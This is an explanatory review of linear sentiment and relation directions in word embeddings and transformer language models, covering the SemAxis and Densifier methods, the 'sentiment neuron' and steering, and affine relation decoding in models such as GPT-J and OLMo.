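| Word | Judging | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| good | 5 | 1 |
| bad | 5 | −1 |
| charming | 1 | 1 |
| awful | 6 | −1 |

"Good" and "bad" have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Subtracting "bad" from "good" cancels the part they share and leaves (0, 2). The dot product with this offset is 2 for "good" and "charming" and −2 for "bad" and "awful". Ranking words by their cosine with "good" alone wrongly puts "awful" (0.93) above "charming" (0.83).

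This works with real vectors only if the contexts of "good" and "bad" differ at least a little. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) suggests that they do, because negative words tend to occur in negative contexts. For example, if "complained" is more likely to appear near "bad" than near "good", then by the ratio argument the offset between "good" and "bad" has a component along the neighbour vector of "complained".

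### Finding the axis with seed words

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, start from ten positive seed words, such as "good", "lovely" and "excellent", and ten negative ones, such as "bad", "horrible" and "poor". They compute

axis = average of the positive vectors − average of the negative vectors

score(w) = cos(w, axis)

Caliskan and colleagues scored occupations for gender in much the same way.

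An and colleagues tested the axis on Google's word2vec vectors by comparing its word scores with two references. The first was the General Inquirer, a 1966 dictionary that labels words as positive or negative. They measured agreement with it by the AUC, here the percentage of cases in which a random positive word scores higher than a random negative one. The second was a large set of human ratings of how pleasant words are. They measured agreement with these ratings by Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that the scores and the ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

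SemAxis reached an AUC of 92.2 and a tau of 0.48. Ignoring ties, this tau means that 74% of pairs were in the same order. So the axis is good at telling positive words from negative ones but less good at grading them. Neutral words are also difficult, and SemAxis got an F1 score of 61.0 out of 100 when sorting words into positive, negative and neutral.

The comparison with other methods is less clear than An and colleagues suggest. Two of those methods are Densifier, from Rothe and colleagues, and SentProp, from *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016). SentProp links each word to its nearest neighbours and spreads the seeds' labels along the links, without using an axis. An's and Hamilton's teams tested these methods with the same vectors, seeds and measures.

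| Method | AUC, An and colleagues | Tau, An and colleagues | AUC, Hamilton and colleagues | Tau, Hamilton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAxis | 92.2 | 0.48 | | |
| Densifier | 91.0 | 0.46 | 93.3 | 0.50 |
| SentProp | 88.4 | 0.41 | 90.6 | 0.44 |

An and colleagues ran Hamilton's code and got lower scores. The gap between the two runs of Densifier is larger than SemAxis's lead, so we can't tell from the table which method is best. The table does show that a simple difference of averages is about as good as methods that take much more computation.

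### Rotating sentiment onto one coordinate

Densifier learns its axis from labelled words. It rotates the whole vector space so that sentiment ends up on a single coordinate, the reverse of the rotation in the toy example at the start, which spread gender over two coordinates. If *q* is the length-one vector that becomes the new coordinate, the position of a word *w* on it is *q* · *w*. Training looks for a rotation that makes

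|*q* · (*v* − *w*)|

large when *v* and *w* have opposite labels and small when they have the same label. A rotation leaves every distance and every cosine as it was. "Good" and "bad" are therefore just as close in the full space afterwards, even though one coordinate now separates them.

Rothe and colleagues tested this on 1,315 words and phrases from a 2015 competition on Twitter language. Trained on the 12,601 lexicon words that had vectors, Densifier reached a tau of 0.654, compared with 0.626 for the competition's winner. With just 77 training words, it still reached 0.627. Its most positive words included hashtags such as "#blessed", although the training lexicon contained no hashtags.

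In the original vectors, sentiment was spread over many coordinates. When Rothe and colleagues fitted a linear scale to only the first n coordinates, performance began to drop once n fell below 200. With Densifier, one coordinate did as well as many. They take this as a sign that one dimension holds all the sentiment information needed for building a lexicon. But the test couldn't have detected sentiment information that needs two dimensions, because it mapped each larger subspace linearly onto a single scale, which amounts to choosing one direction. Rothe and colleagues expect that separating fear, sadness and anger would take more than one dimension.

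Although sentiment can lie along a single direction, shorter word vectors also capture it less accurately. On Twitter words, word2vec vectors with 60 numbers per word gave a tau of 0.568, against 0.661 for vectors with 400. Similarly, *Do Word Embeddings Really Understand Loughran-McDonald's Polarities?* (2021) found that shrinking word2vec vectors trained on financial news made positive words more similar both to one another and to negative words. Shorter vectors probably have too few dimensions to capture the small differences in context on which the sentiment direction depends.

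### Scales between opposites

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested how far this method extends beyond sentiment. They defined each scale by three words at each end, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine offsets between opposite words. Then they projected the GloVe vectors of animals, cities, professions and other things onto the scale, and compared the results with ratings from 25 people.

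The median correlation across 52 combinations of category and scale was 0.47. Here are some of the results, including the two for valence, the psychologists' term for how positive or negative something is.

| Things rated | Scale | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First names | Gender | 0.94 |
| Professions | Gender | 0.92 |
| Mythological creatures | Danger | 0.72 |
| Mythological creatures | Valence | 0.64 |
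| Professions | Valence | 0.38 |
| Animals | Weight | 0.07 |
| Cities | Cost | −0.16 |

Valence does worse here than gender. For professions, the projection put only 59% of pairs in the same order as people did, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. These tests are harder than the sentiment lexicons because nearly all the words are nouns and none is a synonym for "good". People agreed well with one another on most scales, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the failures.

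The subtraction was essential. When Grand and colleagues projected onto only one end of a scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. We would expect this from the toy example, since projecting onto one end alone mostly measures what the two opposites share.

The nine offsets that make up a scale are far from parallel. On average, each had a cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, an angle of about 58 degrees. This overstates the agreement, because each offset shares a word with four of the other eight. As with gender, the evidence is much better for linear readout than for parallel offsets.

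Opposites in general don't share an offset either. An and colleagues built 732 axes from pairs of antonyms, such as clean–dirty and respectful–disrespectful. After they removed near-duplicates, the average absolute cosine between two axes was 0.062, hardly more than between random directions in 300 dimensions. This fits 3CosAdd's poor results on antonyms.

### The choice of seeds and of text

Seed words are labels, and the result depends on which ones the researcher picks, although Grand and colleagues describe their method as nearly unsupervised because it needs a few antonyms and no ratings. An and colleagues tried all 100 pairs of one positive and one negative seed from their lists and got an average AUC of 78.2. "Good" and "bad" gave 92.4, slightly more than all 20 seeds together, while "happy" and "evil" gave 67.2. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each seed raised the average only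 to 80.6, though it also raised the minimum to above 71. Seeds taken from the extremes of two published sentiment lexicons gave 77.8 and 67.5, no better than the average pair.

The vectors alone don't show that "good" and "bad" are the best pair. Finding that out requires checking against a lexicon, which makes the lexicon training data. Still, 20 seed words can't determine the sentiment of the rest of the vocabulary by themselves. If the vectors held no information about sentiment, an axis through the seeds would do no better than chance on other words. So people specify which direction to look for, but the information about other words' sentiment has to be in the vectors already.

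The training text matters as much as the seed words, because a word's sentiment varies by topic and period. "Soft" is a compliment for a toy animal but an insult for an athlete, and "terrific" was once strongly negative. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that over 5% of positive and negative words completely reversed sentiment in 150 years of American English. A static vector averages over all of a word's uses in the training text, so an axis from news articles can give the wrong sentiment for a sports forum.

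Hamilton and colleagues also trained vectors on smaller and more specialised texts. The table gives the AUC for Densifier, which looks for one direction, and for SentProp, which uses neighbouring vectors.

| Training text | Number of words | Densifier | SentProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 100 billion | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| Twitter | about 1 billion | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| American English, 2000s | about 20 million | 77.4 | 83.8 |
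| Financial documents | about 20 million | 80.2 | 91.6 |

The single direction did clearly worse with small corpora. Financial documents contain enough information to reach an AUC of 91.6, but Densifier didn't reach that score with one direction and about 20 seeds. Corpus size may not be the only cause, since the vectors for the two small corpora came from compressed PMI tables rather than word2vec.

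### A network that predicts reviews letter by letter

All these methods give a word the same score in every sentence, so "bad" keeps its score even in "not bad". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI looked for sentiment in a network whose vector changes as it processes text.

Sentiment can shape a network's vectors because the network was trained on sentiment labels. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) describes a Czech network trained this way, in which the direction of greatest variation between words appeared to be valence. Radford and colleagues trained their network without labels, only to predict the next byte of an Amazon product review. A byte is roughly one character in English, so the network didn't start from words.

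It was a type of recurrent network called a long short-term memory network (LSTM), with 4,096 units. Each unit holds one number. At every byte, the network updates the list of numbers *c*, known as the cell state, by the rule

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ u(t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The list f(t) contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each unit keeps of its old value. The list u(t) contains new values, and i(t) sets how much each unit adds of its new value. The network computes all three lists from the current byte and its own previous state. In the multiplicative version that Radford and colleagues chose, the current byte also changes how the network uses that previous state.

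They trained it for about a month on 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes. By the end of training, it averaged 1.12 bits per byte, which means it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46%.

### One unit among 4,096

To turn a text into a vector, Radford and colleagues ran the network over it and took the cell state after the last byte, squashing each number into the range from −1 to 1. On these vectors they trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to recognise positive reviews. Its training minimised

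prediction error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ are the weights on the units and λ is a constant. The second term, called an L1 penalty, makes every non-zero weight costly, so units that help little end up with a weight of zero. This is useful when there are thousands of units and few labelled examples.

The classifier got 91.8% right on sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models, and the classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat that. Radford and colleagues inspected the weights to find out why so few were enough, and noticed one unit that stood out from the rest.

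They then tested this unit alone on IMDB film reviews. Its values at the end of the reviews formed two clear humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold between them classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost all the sentiment information the network retains is in this one unit.

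An accuracy of 92.30% is impressive for a single unit, but it isn't evidence that the network understands context, because an older linear classifier that used only words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the same reviews. The network learned without labels, but Radford and colleagues needed them to find which of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment.

The unit's course through a review shows more directly what static vectors lack. Radford and colleagues coloured the text of six reviews by the unit's value at each character. The value rose and fell along the way, like a running estimate of how positive the current passage was. (They drew the six at random from 100 reviews that they had chosen for their strong contrasts, so most reviews probably look less striking.)

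Radford and colleagues don't settle why a network that predicts letters would keep track of sentiment, but they suggest that it helps with prediction. After three sentences of complaint, "disappointed" is more likely to come next than "delighted". Hinton's family-tree network likewise learned the features that helped with its task.

### Fixing the unit's value

A network trained to predict the next byte can also generate text by choosing a byte, adding it to the end and predicting again. Radford and colleagues generated reviews this way while holding the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 throughout. One review generated at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one generated at −1 called its product "A waste of time and money."

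Holding unit *k* at 1 is the same as adding

(1 − c_k) · (0, …, 0, 1, 0, …, 0)

at every step, with the single 1 in position *k*. It is therefore an early form of steering, and it provides a kind of evidence that word analogies can't, because changing the number changed what the network wrote. So the rest of the network uses the unit, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

Radford and colleagues gave only a handful of samples and no success rate. They noted that the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, such as "Great little item." They suspected this came from the training data, in which five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one.

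Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of fixing the unit's value in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave a network of the same design 1,000 real reviews as starting points, and it wrote 20 new reviews from each. A separate classifier then judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. With Amazon reviews, fixing the unit raised the share that did from 63.2% to 70.7%. With Yelp reviews, which are mostly of restaurants and other local businesses, the share was 70.1% with the unit fixed and 71.0% without, a difference within the margin of error. The unit's effect in this test was moderate at most, although the starting review already gave the network a strong hint about sentiment whether or not the unit was fixed.

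### Results outside product reviews

Radford and colleagues also report tests on which the network's vectors did less well. These tests used all 4,096 units, so the weaker results reflect limits in what the whole network had learned, not just in the sentiment unit.

On Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Using ten thousand times as many raised it by little more than one percentage point, and the full dataset of 598,000 reviews gave 95.22%. A linear classifier that counts words and phrases of up to five words got 95.64%. "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests that one reason may be that Yelp reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which hardly come up in product reviews. It also suggests that the network concentrates on the last few sentences of a long text.

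It did worse still on sentences far from any review. In one test, a program rates how closely two sentences, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", are related. The network's ratings correlated at 0.79 with people's, compared with 0.86 for an earlier network trained on books. The sentiment unit thus mainly represents sentiment as customers express it. Names for units can be too broad or too narrow. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, mentions a "horse racing" unit that was found to respond to racing in general when researchers wrote new test sentences for it.

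### A unit is one coordinate axis

The "sentiment neuron" is a single coordinate of the network's vector. Reading its value is the same as taking the dot product of the network's vector with a vector that has a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. Every neuron therefore defines a direction, but a direction can also combine all 4,096 coordinates in any proportion.

In word2vec, the training loss gives no reason for such alignment. It depends only on dot products between target vectors and neighbour vectors. If Q is any rotation, then

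(Q*w*) · (Q*c*) = *w* · *c*

so rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss exactly as it was. Which coordinate represents what is then arbitrary. Rothe and colleagues simply chose the first coordinate for sentiment, the eleventh for how concrete a word is and the twenty-first for how common it is.

An LSTM is different because its update rule works on each unit separately. If sentiment has its own unit, the network can keep it while discarding the last word by setting f(t) to 1 for that unit and 0 for the others. This doesn't work if sentiment is spread over all the units. Radford and colleagues suggest that updating units separately may make the network more likely to align concepts with individual units.

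Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, provide some support for this. They trained the network again from scratch and also found one strongly predictive unit. Its sign was reversed, with high values for negative reviews, as in another reproduction by the chip company Nvidia. Sentiment is unlikely to have lined up with a single unit by chance, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the nearest coordinate axis. A sentiment unit is therefore evidence for a sentiment direction, and also that something about the LSTM aligned that direction with one unit. A concept may still have a direction when no single unit tracks it, and researchers have looked for sentiment directions in transformers.

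### What is left without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest then examined the claim that this one unit holds almost all the sentiment information. They trained linear classifiers on all the original network's units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Texts | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
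|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Short film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, so the other units evidently also contain a great deal about sentiment. The unit alone was nearly as accurate as the full set on the long IMDB reviews, as Radford and colleagues had found, but was about three points behind on the shorter texts.

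Information about sentiment is also spread across many units. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. They also removed units one at a time, starting with those that had the largest weights, and accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit only when about 100 of the 4,096 units were left.

These experiments removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's input. The unit was still active while the network processed a review and could influence all the others at the next byte, so some of the information in the other units may have come from it. The deletion results show that a classifier can do without the unit. This doesn't contradict the experiment in which Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value, which showed that the network uses it when generating text.

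The results are also not evidence against a sentiment direction. All the classifiers were linear, so each predicts sentiment along some direction. The classifier without the sentiment unit uses a direction perpendicular to that unit's axis and is about as accurate as the classifier with every unit, so at least two perpendicular directions predict sentiment well. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same for gender in word vectors. The phrase "the sentiment direction" therefore suggests more uniqueness than either case supports.

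Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how much the cell state depends on the end of a text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what it would get by calling everything positive. A single added word made little difference to IMDB reviews, which are roughly ten times as long, but ten added words reduced accuracy there to 50.30%. These results fit the idea that the cell state holds a running estimate that follows the current passage. When the classifier instead used each unit's average value over the whole text, adding "Wonderful" did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy on the unaltered sentences was lower, at 88.03%.

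## Does arithmetic on word pairs work inside transformer language models?

The result of king − man + woman in a transformer depends on which sentences and which layer the vectors come from. Mahajan and colleagues took the final hidden states for single words from Llama 3, and these did poorly.

A word may also be split into several tokens. GPT-2 has one token for "purple" but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so no single vector represents the capitalised word. A transformer also uses many layers of computation to get from "France" in a prompt to "Paris" in the output, and that computation need not amount to adding a fixed offset.

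### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which works on one token's hidden state at a time. Both steps add their output to the hidden state. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for word2vec's arithmetic in these additions.

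GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, was given one worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. Decoding the hidden state at each layer as if it were the last shows which word the model would output at that point. The top word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19, where the feedforward step added a vector we can call *o*_city.

To test whether *o*_city works for other countries, they gave the model a prompt that repeated the meaningless sequence "table mug free China" several times and never mentioned capitals. When they replaced the feedforward outputs in the last few layers with *o*_city, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. They did the same for two other tasks, each with its own vector.

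| Task | Example | Correct answer came first (%) | Vector had no real effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | China : Beijing | 21.3 | 37 |
| Capitalisation | silver : Silver | 53.5 | 4 |
| Past tense | abolish : abolished | 7.8 | 19 |

The answer could be any token in the vocabulary, including the question word. When the vector did not change the top word, that word was usually the question word. 3CosAdd fails the same way without the exclusion rule. But the correct capital typically rose from about tenth place to third. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made words lower-case, as expected if the vector is an offset.

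Adding a vector changed the model's output, which is evidence of steering. It is weaker evidence that each country and its capital differ by the same offset, because *o*_city might favour capitals in general, with the existing association between China and Beijing determining which capital the model outputs. One of the wrong answers, "Vienna" for Armenia, fits this explanation. Averaged offsets between static vectors have the same limitation.

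The switch from question word to answer also appeared in larger models, including the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, only the capitalisation vector worked well. Merullo and colleagues found no switch for three relations that aren't one-to-one, such as country and language. Noun plurals are among the easiest relations for static vectors, but the switch appeared for them only some of the time in GPT-2 Medium.

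Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to answer by adding a task vector if it trains on questions and answers. Their proof assumes much of the parallelogram. If we ignore noise and irrelevant meanings, a question word has the vector 0.1*a* + *b* and its answer has *a* + *b*, where *a* stands for the task and *b* for the particular pair. Every pair for a given task therefore has the same offset, 0.9*a*, before training begins, and the model only has to learn which *a* to add. They limit their claims to factual questions with one-token answers.

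### From a fixed offset to a linear map

In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", Miles Davis is the subject and the trumpet is the object. Let *s* be the hidden state of the subject at some middle layer, and *o* the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. A more general idea than a fixed offset is that each relation has a matrix W and a vector *b* such that

*o* ≈ W*s* + *b*

This is called an affine map. The offset from *s* to *o* is then

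*o* − *s* ≈ (W − I)*s* + *b*

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If W = I, the first term disappears and every pair has the same offset *b*. With any other W, the offset generally varies with the subject.

The circle of months shows what this adds. No single offset leads from each month to the next, but a rotation by 30 degrees does:

W = [0.87 −0.5; 0.5 0.87], *b* = 0

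An affine map can rotate January at (1, 0) to February at (0.87, 0.5), and the same rotation works for the other months. An affine map can also handle many-to-one relations. "Plum" and "peach" can't both have exactly the same offset to "fruit", but the map's matrix W can remove whatever distinguishes them, so that both go to the same point.

The extra freedom makes it easier for the map to succeed for the wrong reason. If W is zero, the map returns *b* for every subject, which will often be right when most subjects have the same answer.

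In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) calculated W by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight examples. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. The average understated these changes, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

They evaluated the maps in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same first token as the full model for new subjects, with the whole vocabulary to choose from. Causality measures steering. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they ran the map backwards from the difference between the two objects' final states,

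Δ*s* = W⁻¹(*o*_guitar − *o*_trumpet)

and added the result to the hidden state of "Miles Davis". (They used an approximate inverse, because small errors in W would otherwise dominate.) The edit counts as a success if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. Here are some results for GPT-J, in percent.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and superlative | 93 | 97 |
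| Country and capital | 84 | 94 |
| Athlete and sport | 78 | 90 |
| Person and occupation | 41 | 55 |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. The average across all of them was 59%, compared with 17% when the map ignored the subject. Setting W to the identity, so that the map only adds a constant offset to the subject, did worse than the full map on every type of relation.

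For companies and their CEOs, none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6%. Missing knowledge can't explain the low scores, because they tested only facts that GPT-J gets right. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

### What the matrix and the constant each contribute

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) applied these maps to BATS, with and without the constant added to W*s*. The faithfulness for GPT-J is given below in percent.

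| Relations | W*s* + *b* | W*s* alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 inflections and derivations | 95 | 90 |
| Other relations | 61 | 40 |

Adding a constant to *s*, without W, failed on inflections and derivations, even though inflected pairs of word vectors have some of the most nearly parallel offsets. This may be because word-vector offsets connect two vectors in the same space, whereas these maps run from a middle layer to the last one. If the two layers represent the same word differently, W has to translate between layers as well as express the relation. A constant offset could then fail even if "walk" and "walked" differ by a regular offset within each layer. The same applies to the comparison by Hernandez and colleagues.

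Scoring only the first token may also be a problem. A derived word may begin with the same token as its base, so a map that merely copied the base would get credit. Xia and Kalita checked for this in GPT-J and found that the maps consistently ranked the correct forms above bare stems.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested the two parts of the map W*s* + *b* separately in OLMo-3-7B. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which the model knew both cities. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its W*s* with the one from the largest-city map, but *b* alone gave none. When they instead combined *b* from the largest-city map with W*s* from the capital map, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8.

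In this small test, the constant mostly determines which relation the map computes, while W*s* carries the information about which country it is. If two relations share the same W, the final states for a country's capital and its largest city differ by the same vector for every country. So part of the idea behind word-vector arithmetic still holds, as an offset between two answers about the same subject.

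### Parallelograms in part of the hidden state

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, stayed closer to the original experiment by computing, for example, Athens − Greece + China with vectors from a single layer of Llama-2-7b. They suspected that information unrelated to meaning, such as spelling, was interfering with the arithmetic.

To remove it, they used the model's attention heads, the parts of the attention step that copy information between tokens. Earlier work had identified concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, and token heads, which copy its exact form. Each head has two weight matrices, V and O, whose product OV determines what it copies. Feucht and colleagues added up the products for 80 concept heads to get one matrix L, and multiplied every word's hidden state by it. Since

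L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China = L(Athens − Greece + China)

the arithmetic is the same as before, but L suppresses some differences between the vectors. The offsets then only have to agree in what L keeps.

Accuracy rose from 47% with the raw hidden states to 80% with L. It stayed about the same when the researchers reduced L from 4,096 dimensions to 256, so a small part of the space is enough. L wasn't fitted to the analogies, because the heads were chosen for their copying behaviour. Summing all the attention heads instead worked less well on most tasks.

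The program could choose the question words as answers, and its wrong answers were often question words, so the exclusion rule did not inflate these scores. But it chose only among words from the same task, which meant 46 words for the common capitals in the Google test set. The 80% therefore isn't comparable with word2vec's scores from searching a whole vocabulary.

Adding context improved accuracy on some tasks. The researchers usually put the same phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries. Without a phrase, accuracy on currencies was much lower, probably because a word like "real" is ambiguous on its own.

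Token heads worked better for many spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Noun plurals worked with both kinds of head. Opposites such as possible and impossible did badly, as the algebra of symmetric relations predicts. Feucht and colleagues found parallelograms for some relations, but the part of the hidden state that contains them varies by relation.

### Fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer an explanation for parallel offsets between whole sentences. They suppose that a model represents "the actor will see the chef" by combining each word, the filler, with its role in the sentence:

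*h* = M(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + *c*

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, M is a matrix and *c* a constant vector. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" changes only the first term, so the offset is

M((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

This is the same whatever the verb and object are, so two pairs of sentences with the same replacement form a parallelogram.

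Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences made from 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained over 60% of the variance in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B at the final full stop. For three models designed to produce sentence vectors, it explained over 90%. They also tested sentence analogies without excluding the question's own sentences from the possible answers, and offsets calculated from the formula were at least as accurate as offsets between the models' own vectors.

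In one of the sentence-vector models, ModernBERT, the offsets of matching pairs had an average cosine of 0.89, far higher than for inflections in word2vec. But this case is easier because both pairs replace the same word with the same other word, whereas man : woman :: king : queen has four different words. Explaining that analogy with fillers and roles would require treating gender as a role that "king" and "man" fill in the same way, much as the attribute model does for static vectors.

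Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on analogies between different entities. They invented two groups of entities with the same pattern of relations inside each, and a special token *f* that links each entity to its counterpart. The models saw most of the counterparts in training and had to predict the rest, with no candidates removed. Successful models did this by adding a vector:

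counterpart ≈ entity + *f*

The models first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two facts together, and only then solved new analogies. They never reached that last stage if there were too few kinds of relation or the penalty on large weights was too strong. These models were trained directly on analogies, unlike word2vec, so the experiment shows that transformers can learn a constant offset, but not that training on ordinary text produces one. However, Minegishi and colleagues report similar signs of alignment in pretrained language models, where it develops from layer to layer.

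### Why capitals work and CEOs don't

For static vectors, 3CosAdd does far better on capitals, which often appear near their countries in text, than on currencies, which rarely do. Merullo, Smith and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in transformers (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025). They counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and fitted affine maps for 24 factual relations.

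In OLMo-7B, the average number of subject-object co-occurrences correlated with causality at 0.82. The frequency of the subject or object alone was a weaker predictor. Causality was consistently above 90% once a relation's pairs occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The OLMo models reached this level even early in training if they had already seen enough examples.

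The model can know some facts without having a good map for them. OLMo-7B correctly matched 84% of stars to their constellations after five examples, but the map's causality score was only 44%. These pairs occurred together about 21 times on average.

The correlation doesn't show that co-occurrence produces the linear maps. In static vectors, analogies still work after all sentences that contain both words of a pair are deleted from the training text. The same experiment on a transformer would be more informative than a correlation across 24 relations, though the deletion might also prevent the model from learning the facts.

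Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B. Across 28 relations, co-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, though this isn't directly comparable with 0.82 because the relations and the measure differ. A better predictor was how prominent the answer already was in the subject's hidden state. They estimated this with a prompt that gave the subject's name followed by "is known for" and didn't mention the relation. Prominence had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

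On this account, a linear map works for capitals because the hidden state of "France" already contains "Paris" prominently. In OLMo-3-7B, the capital map was 87.5% faithful, while the map from people to their fathers was 7.5% faithful.

The number of possible answers also matters. Maps from first names to genders, which have only two possible answers, did better than the prominence of the answer predicted, while maps to fathers, mothers and CEOs, which each have hundreds, did worse. Scoring only the first token can make a map look better than it is. When asked where people had studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always returned "University" would be 59% faithful without identifying any university.

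Results also vary between models and with the wording of the question. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, asked models whether a sentence's tense was "past", "present" or "future", with no other options. They then trained a linear probe to predict the model's three probabilities from its hidden state for the sentence without the question. The average mismatch, where zero is a perfect fit, was about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B. Because there were so few options and the probe was trained, this is evidence for linear readout, not for shared offsets.

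### The same shape in a different direction

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from Gemma-2-2B to make vectors for 18 words and phrases about water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. They then compared offsets within one set to offsets within the other. If the model used one direction for warmth, the offset from icy to boiling water would be roughly parallel to the offset from 1 °C to 100 °C.

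Matching offsets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.07. Even among the temperatures, the offsets from colder to warmer had an average cosine of just 0.24 with one another.

The researchers then compared the arrangement of offsets within each group. If two water offsets are similar, are the matching temperature offsets similar too? The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the words. (The shuffled figure is above zero because offsets that share a word tend to be similar anyway.)

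Two identical triangles in perpendicular planes would give the same kind of result. A suitable W could turn one into the other, but no constant offset could. Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement between words for argument and words for war. Their test doesn't search for an answer or exclude any words, but it depends on the researchers' choice of which water word matches which temperature. A model can therefore represent an analogy in how its vectors are arranged even when king − man + woman arithmetic would fail on it.

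### Old objections and newer models

The table lists what each test on pretrained models allowed as an answer.

| Study | Main models | Possible answers | Question words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues (2023) | GPT-2 Medium | Whole vocabulary | Allowed |
| Hernandez and colleagues | GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-13B | Whole vocabulary, first token only | Allowed |
| Xia and Kalita | GPT-J, Llama-7b | Whole vocabulary, one token | Allowed |
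| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | Words in the same task | Allowed |
| Merullo and colleagues (2025) | OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, GPT-J | Whole vocabulary, first token only | Allowed |
| Zhang and McCoy | Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B, GPT-OSS-20B | All the test sentences | Allowed |
| Valer and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B | A few fixed options | Not applicable |
| Rohweder and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B and six others | Whole vocabulary, first token only | Allowed |
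| Cowley and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | No search | Not applicable |

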